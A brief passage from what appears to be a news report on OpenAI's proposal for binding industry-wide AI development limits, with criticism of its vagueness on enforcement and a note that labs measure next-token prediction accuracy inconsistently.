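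Both proposals would bind every company, which a voluntary delay can't do. But UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this differently, so companies could not yet use the figures to check whether a rival was within the limit.
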